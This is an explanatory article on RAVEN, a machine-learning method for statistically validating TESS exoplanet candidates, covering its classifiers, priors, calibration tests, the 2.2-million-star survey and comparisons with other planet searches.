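The simulations don't include systems with several transiting planets, shifts in transit times or brown dwarfs. A classifier trained on only one planet per star can treat a second planet's transits as unexplained variability. Masking those transits improves the probabilities, but they must be known in advance.

### What the classifiers receive

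RAVEN's classifiers receive more than 30 numbers calculated from the light curve and from star catalogues, unlike the neural networks for Kepler, which received the light curve itself. These include the star's brightness, colour, distance and radius, and the depth, duration and period of the dip. The team left out the star's temperature and surface gravity, which would have been hard to calculate for simulated blends of several stars.

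Many of the measurements are numerical versions of the checks that astronomers make by eye:

- **Shape:** A fit with a trapezoid shows whether the dip is flat-bottomed or V-shaped.
- **Alternate dips:** The program compares the depth and duration of odd- and even-numbered dips, which often differ in a binary.
- **Second eclipse:** It searches the rest of the orbit for another dip and calculates how reflective a planet would have to be to cause it. An impossibly high value points to an object that shines by its own light.
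- **Strength:** It compares the dip with the scatter in the light curve and checks whether a few unusually deep events account for most of the signal.

The duration of a dip also carries information about the size of the orbit. RAVEN makes a first estimate with this formula, then fits a full transit model:

orbital distance / star radius = (1 + planet radius / star radius) / sin(π × duration / period)

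For the Neptune-sized planet, a duration of 2.6 hours and a period of 72 hours give a ratio of about 9. The true value for a three-day orbit around the Sun is 8.8. If the dip came from a much smaller or larger star hidden in the target's light, the ratio could be far from the value expected from the target's properties.

One of the most influential measurements comes from a self-organising map, a program that groups similar shapes without using labels. The team scaled every dip to the same depth and arranged the shapes on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, placing similar shapes near each other. A new dip goes to the cell it matches best, and the share of planets among the training examples in that cell is the measurement. The map separates planets from eclipsing binaries well, but it is much less useful for ruling out planets that orbit a companion or neighbouring star, because those dips are also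 planetary transits.

### Two ways to classify a signal

RAVEN gives the measurements to two kinds of classifier. The first uses decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the dip lasts longer than four hours or whether a second eclipse exceeds a certain depth. Training chooses the questions and cut-off values that best separate planets from false positives. A single large tree tends to fit the accidental details of its training examples, so it does poorly on new ones.

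Gradient boosting avoids much of this problem by combining many small trees. The first tree makes rough predictions, and each later tree corrects the errors that remain. In RAVEN, each tree applies at most six tests in a row and makes only a small correction. The corrections add up to the logarithm of the odds that the signal is a planet. For example, if 400 trees each added 0.01, the total would be 4, so the odds would be e⁴, or about 55 to 1, a probability of 98%. Training can add thousands of trees but stops when adding more no longer improves predictions on a separate set of examples.

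The second kind, a Gaussian process classifier, works by resemblance. It starts from the assumption that signals with similar measurements should have similar probabilities of being planets. For two signals that differ by *r* in some measurement, RAVEN calculates their similarity as

similarity = A × (1 + r² / (2αl²))^(−α)

Here *A* sets the overall scale, *l* is the distance over which the similarity fades, and *α* controls how quickly it fades at large distances. If *A* and *α* are both 1, two signals that differ by one length *l* have a similarity of 0.67, and two that differ by three lengths have a similarity of 0.18. Training finds a separate *l* for each measurement. A measurement with a short *l* matters a lot, because a small difference in it can change the result.

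The classifier summarizes the nearly 70,000 examples in a typical training set with 512 representative points, half from planets and half from false positives, because comparing each signal with every example would be slow. For each signal, it combines the influence of these points into a single value and converts that value into a probability.

RAVEN averages the probabilities from its two classifiers, a Gaussian process and a set of decision trees. The classifiers work differently, so they are less likely to make the same error. To tell planets from bound eclipsing pairs, for instance, the Gaussian process relies mostly on the properties of the star, while the trees rely mostly on the dip in brightness. However, both use the same measurements and simulations, so averaging can't correct mistakes in those.

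The averaged scores must still be well calibrated to be used as probabilities. Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues found that both classifiers were well calibrated overall, but somewhat miscalibrated for four of the eight classes. For bound eclipsing pairs, planets orbiting companion stars, and noise, the deviations were mainly at high probabilities, the range that matters for validation.

### One comparison for each type

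RAVEN compares "planet" separately with each of the seven simulated types and with the noise class, instead of using a single classifier to choose among all the explanations. Each of these eight comparisons uses two classifiers, for a total of 16 trained models.

RAVEN compares pairs of types separately instead of using a single classifier, mainly because some types have far more simulated examples than others. The search recovered 128,222 simulated eclipsing binaries but only 16,990 planets around unseen companions. A single classifier trained on equal numbers of every type would have had to discard most of the binaries, whereas each separate comparison can use all the examples available for its pair. Some comparisons also use extra measurements, such as the shares of light from the target and its neighbours, which are needed for the neighbouring types.

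Separate comparisons also suggest what a rejected signal might be. If a signal scores well against everything except a neighbouring binary, an astronomer knows to observe the neighbours first. The disadvantage is that RAVEN, unlike vespa and TRICERATOPS, doesn't calculate the overall probability that a signal is a planet.

### Adding the priors

Each training set contains as many planets as false positives, so the scores take no account of how common each explanation is. RAVEN adds this information with the same formula as the 2020 Kepler method. The prior for each simulated type is a product:

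prior = chance that it occurs × chance of a usable dip × chance that the search finds it × chance that it is in the right place

The team puts the chance of a planet in RAVEN's range at 0.302 per star, based on Kepler data, and that of a close companion star at 0.039. Planets are therefore almost eight times as common. But eclipsing binaries are much easier to detect, and multiplying the published figures reverses the order:

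| Explanation | Chance that it occurs | Prior, if the dip is on the target | Score needed for a 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 0.302 | 0.0029 | – |
| Eclipsing binary | 0.039 | 0.0074 | 99.6% |
| Bound eclipsing pair | 0.016 | 0.0015 | 98.1% |
| Companion's planet | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 77% |

A signal needs a very high score against an eclipsing binary because the prior favours the binary by about 2.5 to 1, but a mediocre score is enough against a planet orbiting a companion star. The classifiers perform worst on dips caused by planets around other stars, so validation against these scenarios depends heavily on the priors being right.

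RAVEN adjusts the priors for each star using the star's RUWE value from Gaia. If the value is above 1.4, RAVEN treats the target as having a companion. The score a candidate needs against the scenario of a planet orbiting the companion then rises from 77% to about 92%. If the value is below 1.05, RAVEN lowers the chance of a companion, but not to zero, because Gaia can't detect all companions.

For background binaries, RAVEN uses a model of the Milky Way to estimate the chance that an unseen star lies within two arcseconds of the target and is bright enough to cause the dip. A deeper dip requires a brighter background star, so fewer stars qualify. If no star could be bright enough, the prior is zero.

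The noise class has no prior, because nobody knows how often each kind of glitch or stellar variation occurs, and the rate depends on the search. RAVEN uses the score for this class only as a filter, with a threshold of 90%. The team chose this threshold after examining the noise examples that scored above 50% in a test and found that all of those above 87% showed real eclipses.

### Which star is dimming?

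TESS's large pixels make the last factor in the prior, the chance that the dip comes from the target star, especially important. *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation* (2026) argues that validation for TESS must account explicitly for crowding and include the known neighbouring stars. RAVEN does this with a method that Hadjigeorghiou and Armstrong developed as its first component in *The positional probability and true host star identification of TESS exoplanet candidates* (2023).

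The centre of light can move during a dip even when the target itself dims. If a neighbour to the left contributes light, dimming the target shifts the centre to the left. A useful test therefore checks whether the shift matches the one that a dip on the target would cause, rather than rejecting every candidate whose centre of light moves.

The method answers it in four steps:

1. It lists the catalogued stars within 168 arcseconds, or eight TESS pixels, and leaves out those too faint to matter.
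2. It builds an artificial TESS image from their positions and brightnesses and calculates how much light each star adds to the aperture.
3. For each star in turn, it works out how much that star would have to dim to cause the observed dip, and where the centre of light would move.
4. It compares these predictions with the real shift, sector by sector, and converts the agreement into a probability for each star.

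In a test on 655 stars with known planets, the method picked the right star 96.5% of the time.

The probability that the dip is on the target can decide whether a candidate passes. If it is 95%, a planet needs a score of about 89% against a neighbouring binary to reach a final probability of 99%, compared with 99.4% if it is only 50%. The method can only consider catalogued stars, so RAVEN treats unseen background stars separately.

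### The verdict

RAVEN's overall result, the "RAVEN probability", is the lowest of the seven final probabilities. If the Neptune-sized planet got 99.9% against six types and 99.2% against a companion's planet, its RAVEN probability would be 99.2%. Under the rule in the 2025 paper, a signal counts as validated if its RAVEN probability is above 99%, its noise score is above 90% and its implied radius is below eight Earth radii.

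Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues call the requirement to pass every comparison conservative. It is stricter than requiring a signal to pass only one, but it doesn't guarantee a 99% chance that the signal is a planet. A probability of exactly 99% in one comparison means that the false positive is 1/99 as likely as a planet. In the worst case, a signal that passes has exactly 99% in all seven comparisons. The false positives together are then 7/99 as likely as a planet, and the overall probability of a planet is only 93.4%. When only one or two types of false positive are plausible, as in the Neptune example, the overall probability is close to the lowest of the seven.

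For the survey of 2.2 million stars, Lafarga and colleagues raised the threshold for the noise score to 99%. They also fitted a more detailed transit model to each promising signal, recalculated all its measurements and ran the classifiers again. The signal had to pass the 99% thresholds both times. It also needed at least three fully observed transits, at least a 50% chance that the dip came from the target star, and a depth that didn't vary too much between sectors.

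The second run reduced the number of qualifying signals from 220 to 143. The revised periods, durations and depths differed only slightly from the originals, but this was enough to move 77 signals below a threshold. Lafarga and colleagues conclude that such small changes can shift the probabilities by a percentage point or more. A result of 99.2% is therefore less precise than it looks, and requiring signals to pass both runs is a sensible precaution.

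### Why RAVEN has limits

The limit of eight Earth radii is necessary because giant planets, brown dwarfs and the smallest stars are all about as wide as Jupiter, which has 11 times the Earth's radius. They can produce practically the same light curve, so training on more light curves can't teach RAVEN to separate them. Astronomers have had to withdraw some validated giant planets that proved to be small stars, and RAVEN also confused the two in its own tests. Few stars or brown dwarfs are smaller than eight Earth radii, so the limit removes most of the problem. RAVEN can still rank larger candidates for follow-up.

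The period limits restrict RAVEN to signals that repeat within the available data. A planet on a 16-day orbit makes only one or two transits in a single sector. With so few transits, the true period is hard to establish, and a glitch near a gap in the data can be mistaken for a transit.

The depth limit of 300 parts per million excludes dips so shallow that noise would dominate them, but it also excludes most small planets around Sun-like stars. For a star the size of the Sun, the limit corresponds to a planet of about 1.9 Earth radii. An Earth-sized planet passes only if its star is about half the Sun's radius or smaller.

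RAVEN also needs a fairly bright star with a light curve from NASA's processing centre. Other groups prepare their light curves differently, and the classifiers weren't trained on those. Users can enter signals outside these ranges, but the results may be meaningless. For example, real planets larger than 16 Earth radii tend to get low probabilities because the training data contained no planets that large.

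### What people still decide

Astronomers chose which explanations to simulate, which estimates to use for the priors and where to set the thresholds. They also check the results. Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues urge users to look at every candidate before declaring it validated.

Gaps in the data can make a planet with a 20-day period look like one with a 10-day period. RAVEN wasn't trained on planets with wrong periods, so it may give such a signal a high probability of being a planet. Lafarga and colleagues therefore plotted the survey's light curves at other possible periods and removed 79 signals that clearly had the wrong one.

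The researchers also inspected the signals that met every numerical requirement for validation. They left ten unvalidated because the dips were relatively weak or the light curves showed patterns in the noise, although they expected most of these to be real planets.

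## Tests of RAVEN on simulated and already classified signals

The Warwick team tested RAVEN on simulated signals held back from training, whose causes are known, and on real TESS candidates that astronomers had already classified as planets or false positives. RAVEN's scores in these tests could not be verified, so the performance figures below come from similar systems, not RAVEN, and are included to show what such tests can reveal.

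### Separating planets from each type of false positive

RAVEN compares "planet" with eight other explanations, so a test on held-back signals gives eight results, one for each alternative. A single average could hide poor performance on one rare alternative.

The usual measure for each comparison is the area under the curve. Testers draw the curve by varying the score a signal needs to be accepted and, at each setting, plotting the share of planets accepted against the share of false positives accepted. The area is 100% for a perfect classifier and 50% for random guessing, and it equals the chance that a random planet scores higher than a random false positive. The 98.8% result for the 2017 Kepler network was an area under the curve. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* points out that the area does not depend on how many planets and false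 positives the test contains. It therefore allows a fair comparison between types with very different numbers of examples.

However, the area covers every possible setting, while validation uses only the strictest ones. In *ExoMiner++ 2.0*, the NASA-led network had an area of 98.7% on signals from full-frame images. When the team required 95% of the accepted signals to be planets, the network found only 65% of the planets. On TESS's two-minute data, the area was 98.9% and the network found 77%. Some of that gap may come from small differences between the two sets of signals, but an area close to 100% doesn't guarantee that a classifier will find most planets at a strict setting.

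RAVEN was weakest at identifying signals from planets that orbit a star other than the target, and ExoMiner++, the 2025 version of the ExoMiner network, also did poorly on them. Valizadegan and colleagues tested it on 92 signals from possible planets around neighbouring stars, and the best version rejected only 53%.

### Why precision depends on the mix of signals

Two other measures describe a classifier at a particular setting. Precision is the share of accepted signals that are planets, and recall is the share of planets that are accepted. Suppose a classifier accepts 66% of planets and 2% of false positives. These invented rates stay the same in every row below, and only the mix of signals changes:

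| Signals tested | Planets accepted | False positives accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 planets, 500 false positives | 330 | 10 | 97% |
| 50 planets, 950 false positives | 33 | 19 | 63% |
| 10 planets, 990 false positives | about 7 | about 20 | 25% |

Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, the rarer the disease, the less certain it is that a positive result means the patient has it.

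The share of planets in a TESS test set depends partly on how astronomers count. The ExoMiner++ 2.0 team had 70,438 labelled signals from full-frame images, of which 2.6% came from planets and 89% weren't transits or eclipses. If the team had left out that 89% and counted each remaining object once, however often TESS had detected it, planets would have made up 29%. A precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing which count it uses.

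Accuracy, the share of all signals classified correctly, can be even more misleading. A program that rejected all those 70,438 signals would be 97.4% accurate but find no planets.

A recall of 66% means that the classifier fails to accept 34 of every 100 planets. Those planets can stay on the candidate list until someone observes them further. The ExoMiner++ 2.0 paper describes a more realistic mix of 1,000 signals that includes 56 planets. With 95% precision and 80% recall, a network would accept 47 signals, two of them false, and miss 11 planets. RAVEN's validation rule is stricter, because a signal must exceed 99% in all seven comparisons. A planet that RAVEN does not validate may therefore have narrowly failed only one of them.

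Making a classifier reject more false positives of one type can also make it miss more planets. ExoMiner++ 2.0 received extra information about neighbouring stars. It recognized 94% of the false positives from those stars, up from 92%, but found 87% of all planets, down from 91%.

### How priors correct for the mix

RAVEN's scores assume an even mix of planets and false positives, and its priors adjust them to the real one. With only two explanations, the adjustment is simple:

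corrected odds = odds from the score × (number of planets / number of false positives)

A score of 99% corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. If only 50 of 1,000 signals are planets, the ratio of planets to other signals is 1 to 19, so the corrected odds are about 5.2 to 1 and the probability is 84%. To reach a corrected probability of 99%, the signal would need a score of about 99.95%. When planets are rare, the priors raise the score a signal needs, which keeps precision high but lowers recall.

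This correction assumes that only the proportions of the classes change. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) formally states the condition that each class must look the same in use as it did in training. If the false positives in a survey resemble planets more closely than the training examples did, the corrected probabilities will be too high even if the priors are exactly right.

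ExoMiner++ had a precision of 93% on its original labelled signals, but only 76% on another 293 signals that it had not trained on and whose status astronomers settled during 2024. Of these, 151 came from planets and 142 were false positives. ExoMiner++ accepted 147 of the planets and 47 of the false positives.

Precision fell on the new signals because their false positives were harder to recognize, even though the higher share of planets, about half compared with about 6% in the original set, should have raised it. The original set contained many signals that weren't transits, which ExoMiner++ rejected 99.9% of the time, whereas the new false positives had all looked enough like planets to become official candidates. The test was small, with 293 signals from only 72 candidates, but it resembles real use more closely than a test on old labels does.

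Priors can also be wrong. Giacalone and colleagues first gave TRICERATOPS a prior that made planets 10 to 100 times as likely as eclipsing binaries, in line with surveys of how common each is. They reasonably removed it after the program classified some false positives as planets in tests on 68 candidates whose nature was already known. But they also used those candidates to set the program's validation limits, so its results on them are not an independent measure of its performance.

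RAVEN's priors, which favour an eclipsing binary over a planet by about 2.5 to 1, are meant for the raw output of a search. Vetting has already removed many false positives from the official TESS candidate list, sometimes using evidence that RAVEN doesn't receive, so planets may be more common there than the priors imply. If so, a test on that list would make RAVEN look more cautious than necessary, with high precision and low recall.

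### Are signals given 99% planets 99% of the time?

To check calibration, testers group signals by probability and calculate the share of real planets in each group. Among signals given a probability of about 70%, roughly 70% should be planets. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that a classifier can make many mistakes and still be well calibrated, provided that its probabilities for doubtful cases reflect the doubt.

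Checking a 99% probability takes many known cases because errors should be rare. Of 100 signals given a 99% probability of being planets, one should be false on average. If only 97% of such signals were planets, the average would be three, but about a fifth of the time there would still be no more than one. A test of 100 signals therefore can't reliably tell 97% from 99%.

If a system classified 300 signals without error, testers could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%. But a system that was right exactly 99% of the time would manage this only about 5% of the time. With 1,000 signals, it would typically make between 7 and 13 errors, enough for a useful estimate. Armstrong and colleagues set a stricter standard of at least 10,000 test planets for their Kepler method.

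There are too few confirmed TESS planets to meet that standard. Astronomers had confirmed only about 1,000 by October 2026, and only those that RAVEN scored above 99% would help to test that range. Simulations can supply far more, and RAVEN's search recovered more than 43,000 simulated planets.

The Warwick team did check calibration. The three types for which they found problems mainly at high probabilities don't matter equally:

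- **Planets orbiting a companion star:** A score of 77% is usually enough here, so errors near 99% have little effect.
- **Noise:** This score is only a filter, so miscalibration just changes how strict the filter is.
- **Bound eclipsing pairs:** A signal needs a score of about 98%, which is in the affected range. If the scores there are too high, false positives could pass. If they are too low, RAVEN would only miss some planets.

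The final probabilities depend on the priors as well as the scores, so they could be wrong even if the scores are well calibrated on simulated signals. An error in the estimated number of binary stars, for example, would change the final probabilities but not the scores' calibration.

Probabilities near 50% need particular care because a good classifier gives few signals such scores, leaving few cases for checking their accuracy. When Armstrong and colleagues compared their Kepler method with vespa, they found no correlation between the two for candidates with intermediate scores. They advised against using these candidates to count planets, even if each is weighted by its probability.

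### What labelled candidates cannot show

Tests on already classified candidates measure accuracy against existing labels, some of which are wrong. Valizadegan and colleagues found five TESS signals labelled as eclipsing binaries that came from known or confirmed planets. They were mislabelled because software failed to match the signals to the planets' entries. ExoMiner++ had classified all five correctly, but the test counted these classifications as mistakes.

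The Kepler data had similar problems. Armstrong and colleagues examined two planets listed as confirmed that their method had given a probability below 1% of being planets. One, KOI-2708.01, was already a certified false positive, and the dips of the other, KOI-697.01, almost certainly came from a background star. When a classifier and a label disagree, the label is worth checking. A false positive mislabelled as a planet is harder to catch if the classifier also accepts it, because it counts as a success in the test and there is no apparent reason to recheck it.

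Labels may also depend on the same kind of evidence the test is meant to assess. According to *The TESS Objects of Interest Catalog from the TESS Prime Mission* (2021), the TESS project's "confirmed planet" label, like the NASA archive's, includes validated planets. If TRICERATOPS had validated a planet from its TESS light curve and RAVEN then accepted it, the two methods would agree but could share an error, so planets with measured masses make a better test.

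Classified candidates are not typical of all candidates. The TESS team initially gave top priority for follow-up to small planets around bright stars, because astronomers could measure those planets' masses. Weak signals came second, and larger planets and faint stars came third. Astronomers observed some low-priority candidates, but the classified sample still favours bright, well-studied stars. The ExoMiner++ 2.0 team notes that stars observed only in full-frame images have received less scrutiny, and these stars make up much of a survey like RAVEN's.

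Some of the labelled planets are also unusually easy to recognize. The 2021 catalogue's 2,241 candidates included 256 already known planets, many of them from ground-based surveys that mostly found giants with deep transits. Recognizing these is little evidence that RAVEN is right about the planets it validates, which must be smaller than eight Earth radii.

Some false positives show no sign of their nature in the light curve. ExoMiner++ accepted 55 of 240 signals from binaries that astronomers had identified by measuring the star's motion. One of them, TOI-694.01, looked like a planet to the people who examined its light curve. ExoMiner++ accepted all six detections of it in TESS data. Even the detection based on the most data scored 0.92. RAVEN's size limit excludes many such objects, but not those that appear small because of light from an unseen star.

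### What simulations cannot show

Simulated signals held back from training contain the same wrong assumptions as the training set, so testing on them can't reveal those errors. The Warwick researchers discussed this risk before they built RAVEN. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that simulated training data for newer missions must be carefully designed to have realistic distributions. With Kepler, they could use the real distribution of discoveries, which already reflected how common each type of signal was. For TESS, the team reduced the risk by using real light curves and noise.

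Armstrong and colleagues also argued that a systematic error in the measurements does little harm if it affects every signal equally. This argument is good when the training examples and the new candidates come from the same data and software, as they did for Kepler, but weaker for simulations, where an error may affect only the training examples. For instance, if the model of a binary's eclipse were slightly too smooth, real binaries would differ from the simulated ones used to train the classifiers.

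For types that are hard to recognize but rare, such as planets around background stars, they replied that the effect on the overall results would be minimal. This is probably right for those planets, whose dips are usually too shallow to detect. But the argument depends on knowing that a type is rare, which simulations can't establish.

The Kepler method also flagged 1,979 signals, about 6% of the total, as poorly represented in its training examples, and the team did not validate any of them. This kind of check can catch a signal with unusual measurements, but not one whose measurements are wrong and look normal. Nine signals that the Kepler project had never accepted as candidates scored above 99% and passed the team's other checks. All nine were the second eclipses of objects that Kepler's software had already detected. The software had apparently removed the main eclipse before taking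 its measurements, so the measurements showed no sign of a binary.

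## The search of 2.2 million stars and what it found

The University of Warwick announced the results of the RAVEN survey in March 2026. Lafarga and colleagues published the catalogue in volume 548 of *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*. Cui and colleagues had posted a companion paper in January, using the same pipeline to estimate how common planets are. That paper covers most of the same stars and gives exact counts for several steps between a dip in starlight and a planet candidate.

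### Which stars the team searched

Cui and colleagues used light curves that NASA's processing centre had made from full-frame images in Sectors 1 to 55, the first four years of the mission. The centre mostly selects stars brighter than magnitude 13.5 in the TESS band, plus some fainter ones of special interest (fainter stars have higher magnitudes).

The team matched these stars with Gaia's catalogue and kept those brighter than magnitude 14 in Gaia's main band, with a distance known to within about 20% and a surface gravity too high for a giant. Giant stars are poor targets because a planet blocks so little of their light. A planet the size of Jupiter would dim a star ten times as wide as the Sun by only 0.01%.

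Cui and colleagues then kept only F, G and K stars, selecting those with surface temperatures between 3,900 and 7,300 K. The Sun, a G star, is about 5,800 K. This selection left 2,097,359 stars, about 95% as many as in the full survey.

Other teams had already searched many of these stars. MIT's Quick-Look Pipeline makes light curves for every star down to magnitude 13.5. *Two Validated Planets and 179 Candidates* (Lastovka, Barclay and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches of those light curves have produced more than 5,300 official TESS candidates, nearly 70% of the total. NASA's processing centre has also searched its own full-frame light curves for transits since Sector 36, according to *ExoMiner++ 2.0*.

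### From millions of dips to about 2,000 candidates

RAVEN's box search found about 2.2 peaks per star above its thresholds in the run on 100,000 stars that supplied the noise examples for training. At that rate, 2.2 million stars would produce about 4.8 million peaks, nearly all caused by noise, variable stars or binaries.

Before classifying the signals, the team removed any whose depth varied by more than 50% from its average across sectors, or fell below 200 parts per million in any sector. A large change between sectors suggests noise or light from a neighbouring star.

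Cui and colleagues kept a signal if RAVEN gave it a probability above 90% against each of the seven simulated false positives, a noise score above 90%, and a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 10. They chose 90% partly because RAVEN's scores are more reliably calibrated above that level, and partly because a much higher limit would have left too few candidates to count in some ranges of size and period. They then inspected the light curves and removed 60 candidates whose periods were clearly wrong.

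| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| F, G and K stars searched | 2,097,359 |
| Peaks above the search thresholds | about 4.6 million (estimated from the run on 100,000 stars) |
| Signals that passed RAVEN's 90% limits and the signal-to-noise limit | 1,361 |
| Candidates left after removing wrong periods | 1,301 |

Of the 1,301 candidates, 432 were hot Jupiters and 108 were in the Neptunian desert. The sample includes only candidates with radii between 2 and 20 times Earth's. The full survey's list of about 2,000 is longer at least partly because it also includes smaller candidates and candidates around stars outside the F, G and K range.

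Cui and colleagues point out that different thresholds or classifiers would give a different number of candidates. If each of the 1,301 candidates had a probability of exactly 90%, about 130 would be false. More could be false if several types of false positive were plausible for the same signal. Many candidates have much higher probabilities, but a list selected this way should be expected to contain some false planets.

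The same method found 125 candidates among 48,622 F, G and K stars within 100 parsecs (326 light-years). That is 26 per 10,000 stars, compared with 6 per 10,000 in the main sample. Nearby stars tend to look brighter, so their light curves are less noisy and shallower dips are easier to detect.

### From candidates to 118 validated planets

In the full survey, 143 signals still qualified for validation after the second run of the classifiers, and 118 of them made the final list. The team held back ten after looking at them. The other 15 presumably had the wrong period or failed one of the additional requirements, such as having three fully observed transits.

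About 6% of the candidates were validated. Most of the rest could still be planets. The 432 hot Jupiters in the companion sample, a third of its candidates, were all larger than eight Earth radii, so they could not be validated whatever their scores. Other candidates met the 90% limits but not the 99% limits.

All 118 planets are smaller than eight Earth radii and orbit in 16 days or less (Mercury takes 88), because RAVEN is limited to that range. The list therefore can't include an Earth twin or a planet like Jupiter.

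### What "new" means

The 31 new planets are most likely those that no one had detected before. The other 87 would then be known candidates that RAVEN validated.

At least six of the 118 were known candidates. *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation* credits Lafarga and colleagues with publishing TOI-1732 b, TOI-2200 b, TOI-2453 b, TOI-4030 b, TOI-5159 b and TOI-5486 b. All six have TOI numbers, which means they were on the TESS project's candidate list. The imaging study selected only candidates that the project's follow-up group had not yet listed as confirmed or known planets.

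Under this reading, all 118 are newly accepted as planets, but only 31 are new detections. A headline writer could reasonably use either number, as long as they specified which they meant. "AI discovers 118 planets" would be misleading, because other searches had already found the signals of most of them.

The high share of known candidates is expected, since other teams had searched many of the same stars. RAVEN may have found the remaining 31 partly because it searches all of a star's sectors together. A planet observed in four sectors then stands out about twice as clearly as it would in one.

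Publication in a peer-reviewed journal made the 118 planets eligible for the NASA archive's list of confirmed planets. It is unclear how many of them the archive has since added.

### How many of the 118 might be false

If each of the 118 planets had exactly a 1% chance of being false, the expected number of false planets would be 1.18, with a 31% chance that none was false and a 12% chance that three or more were. Validation requires at least a 99% probability that a planet is real. Most of the 118 should exceed that minimum, which would bring the expected number of false planets below one.

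RAVEN applies its 99% limit to each of the seven types of false positive separately, so the overall probability that a signal is a planet could be as low as 93.4%. If it were that low for all 118, about eight would be false. The real number is probably much closer to one than to eight, because few signals resemble all seven types equally.

Both estimates assume RAVEN's priors are right. An error in a prior would shift the probabilities of many planets in the same direction, so one error could lead to several false validations.

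### Six planets checked with another method

The imaging study offers a limited check on those priors. It used TRICERATOPS to calculate false-positive probabilities for TESS candidates. Where sharp images of the star existed, it did so both with and without them. These are the results for the six planets from the Warwick catalogue:

| Planet | False-positive probability with imaging | Without imaging |
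|---|---|---|
| TOI-1732 b | 0.08% | 0.98% |
| TOI-2200 b | no image available | 0.0009% |
| TOI-2453 b | 0.04% | 3.1% |
| TOI-4030 b | 0.13% | 2.5% |
| TOI-5159 b | 0.06% | 4.9% |
| TOI-5486 b | 0.008% | 0.82% |

All six passed the TRICERATOPS limit of 1.5%, but three passed only with the help of an image. RAVEN had validated those three using only light curves and star catalogues.

The two methods differ mainly in how they treat planets that orbit an unseen companion of the target star. In the imaging study, when a planet needed an image to pass, essentially all of the improvement came from ruling out companions. RAVEN relies largely on its priors to dismiss them.

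For these three planets, the images supported RAVEN's conclusion. But the comparison includes only planets that passed both methods, so any in the Warwick catalogue that TRICERATOPS rejected would be missing from the study's list of recovered planets. The results strengthen the case for the six planets but can't be used to estimate how often the two methods agree.

### A search of 54 million stars

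*The T16 Planet Hunt* (Roth, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest rival search, which also produced the most candidates. The Princeton-led project searched 83.7 million light curves of 54.4 million stars from the first year of TESS data and added more than 10,000 candidates in April 2026. "T16" refers to the search's brightness limit, magnitude 16 in the TESS band. A star at that limit appears about a tenth as bright as one at magnitude 13.5.

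The team made its light curves by subtracting a reference image from each TESS image, which removes constant stars and leaves only changes in brightness. This method works well in crowded fields. A program running on graphics processors then searched the light curves for repeating dips. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, sorted the results into planets, eclipsing binaries and light curves with no significant signal.

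The team trained one random forest for stars of all brightnesses and another for faint stars. It had only 91 light curves of known candidates to train the faint-star version, so it added 8,517 simulated planets, using an approach similar to RAVEN's. In tests, the general version identified 87% of planetary transits and the faint-star version 93%.

Further automatic checks removed neighbouring stars that shared the same signal, groups of stars that all dimmed at the same times, and objects too large to be planets. Another random forest, trained on about 4,500 signals that people had classified, then filtered the remaining signals. In a test, it removed about half of the false positives and kept 98% of the signals that people had accepted as transits.

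The team inspected all of the roughly 50,000 signals that were left. This inspection and a check against catalogues of known binaries reduced the list to 13,880 signals from 11,554 sources. Of those sources, 10,091 were new candidates with repeating transits, 411 had only a single transit, and 1,052 were already known candidates.

Roth and colleagues followed up one new candidate, around the star TIC 183374187. Seven radial-velocity measurements with a 6.5-metre telescope in Chile showed that it is a hot Jupiter with a 5.06-day orbit, 1.25 times Jupiter's radius and about 0.56 times its mass. The star is about 12 billion years old. Its Gaia magnitude is about 14.5, too faint for RAVEN's survey to have included it.

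This planet shows that the T16 search can find real planets. As Roth and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how many of their candidates are false or how many planets the search missed. The star's light curve also made it a promising target, so it may not be typical of the other 10,000.

### A stricter search of faint stars

Lastovka and colleagues searched 639,736 stars, also down to magnitude 16, in three areas of the sky that ULTRASAT, a planned ultraviolet telescope, will monitor. These areas are near the ecliptic poles, where TESS has observed some stars in as many as 46 sectors. The team wanted planets whose transits ULTRASAT could also measure, so it looked mostly for large ones.

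To reduce instrumental errors, the team first searched about 10,000 randomly chosen light curves from each sector and counted how many showed a dip at each moment. Real transits should occur at random times, so when unusually many stars seemed to dim at once, the cause was probably a fault in the data. The team ignored those moments, which made up 5 to 15% of each sector. RAVEN handles such faults differently, by learning from examples of real noise.

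The search found 47,823 signals. LEO-Vetter, which applies a series of pass-or-fail tests, classified 46,447 of them as false alarms, 930 as false positives on the target and 184 as signals from neighbouring stars. That left 262 candidates, of which 181 were new.

Ten candidates met the TRICERATOPS limits for validation. The team rejected seven because they were larger than eight Earth radii, the same size limit that RAVEN uses. They ran the calculation 20 more times for each of the remaining three. One had a false-positive probability of 1.3% on the first run but an average of 5.3% over the 20 runs, so they dropped it too. The Warwick team similarly dropped 77 signals after rerunning RAVEN's classifiers.

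The two validated planets have radii of about 2.3 and 3.0 times Earth's and periods of 3.3 and 6.4 days. Both orbit stars brighter than magnitude 12, although the search was for planets around faint stars. The smaller one produces a dip of only 182 parts per million, so RAVEN's depth limit would have excluded it.

### How far the searches agree

| Search | Stars | TESS data | Candidates | Candidates per 10,000 stars | Validated or confirmed |
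|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | 2.2 million | First four years | about 2,000 | 9 | 118 validated |
| Roth and colleagues | 54.4 million | First year | 11,554 | 2 | 1 confirmed |
| Lastovka and colleagues | 639,736 | 4 to 46 sectors per star | 262 | 4 | 2 validated |

RAVEN's higher yield per star is mostly what one would expect from brighter stars with less noisy light curves. The table can't show which list is most reliable, because that would require checking the same signals with different methods.

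Lastovka and colleagues compared their search with T16 in the one area the two share, which contains 263 T16 candidates. Their search detected 206 of them, so the two searches found dips in mostly the same stars. LEO-Vetter accepted only 23 of the 206. It classified 89 as false alarms, 83 as false positives and 11 as signals from neighbouring stars.

Either the T16 list contains many false candidates, LEO-Vetter rejects many real planets, or both. Lastovka and colleagues describe their search as much more conservative. They also had more data for each star, which makes it easier to notice a faint second eclipse or a signal that disappears after one sector. Their rejections therefore deserve some weight, but the team didn't measure how many real planets their tests rejected.

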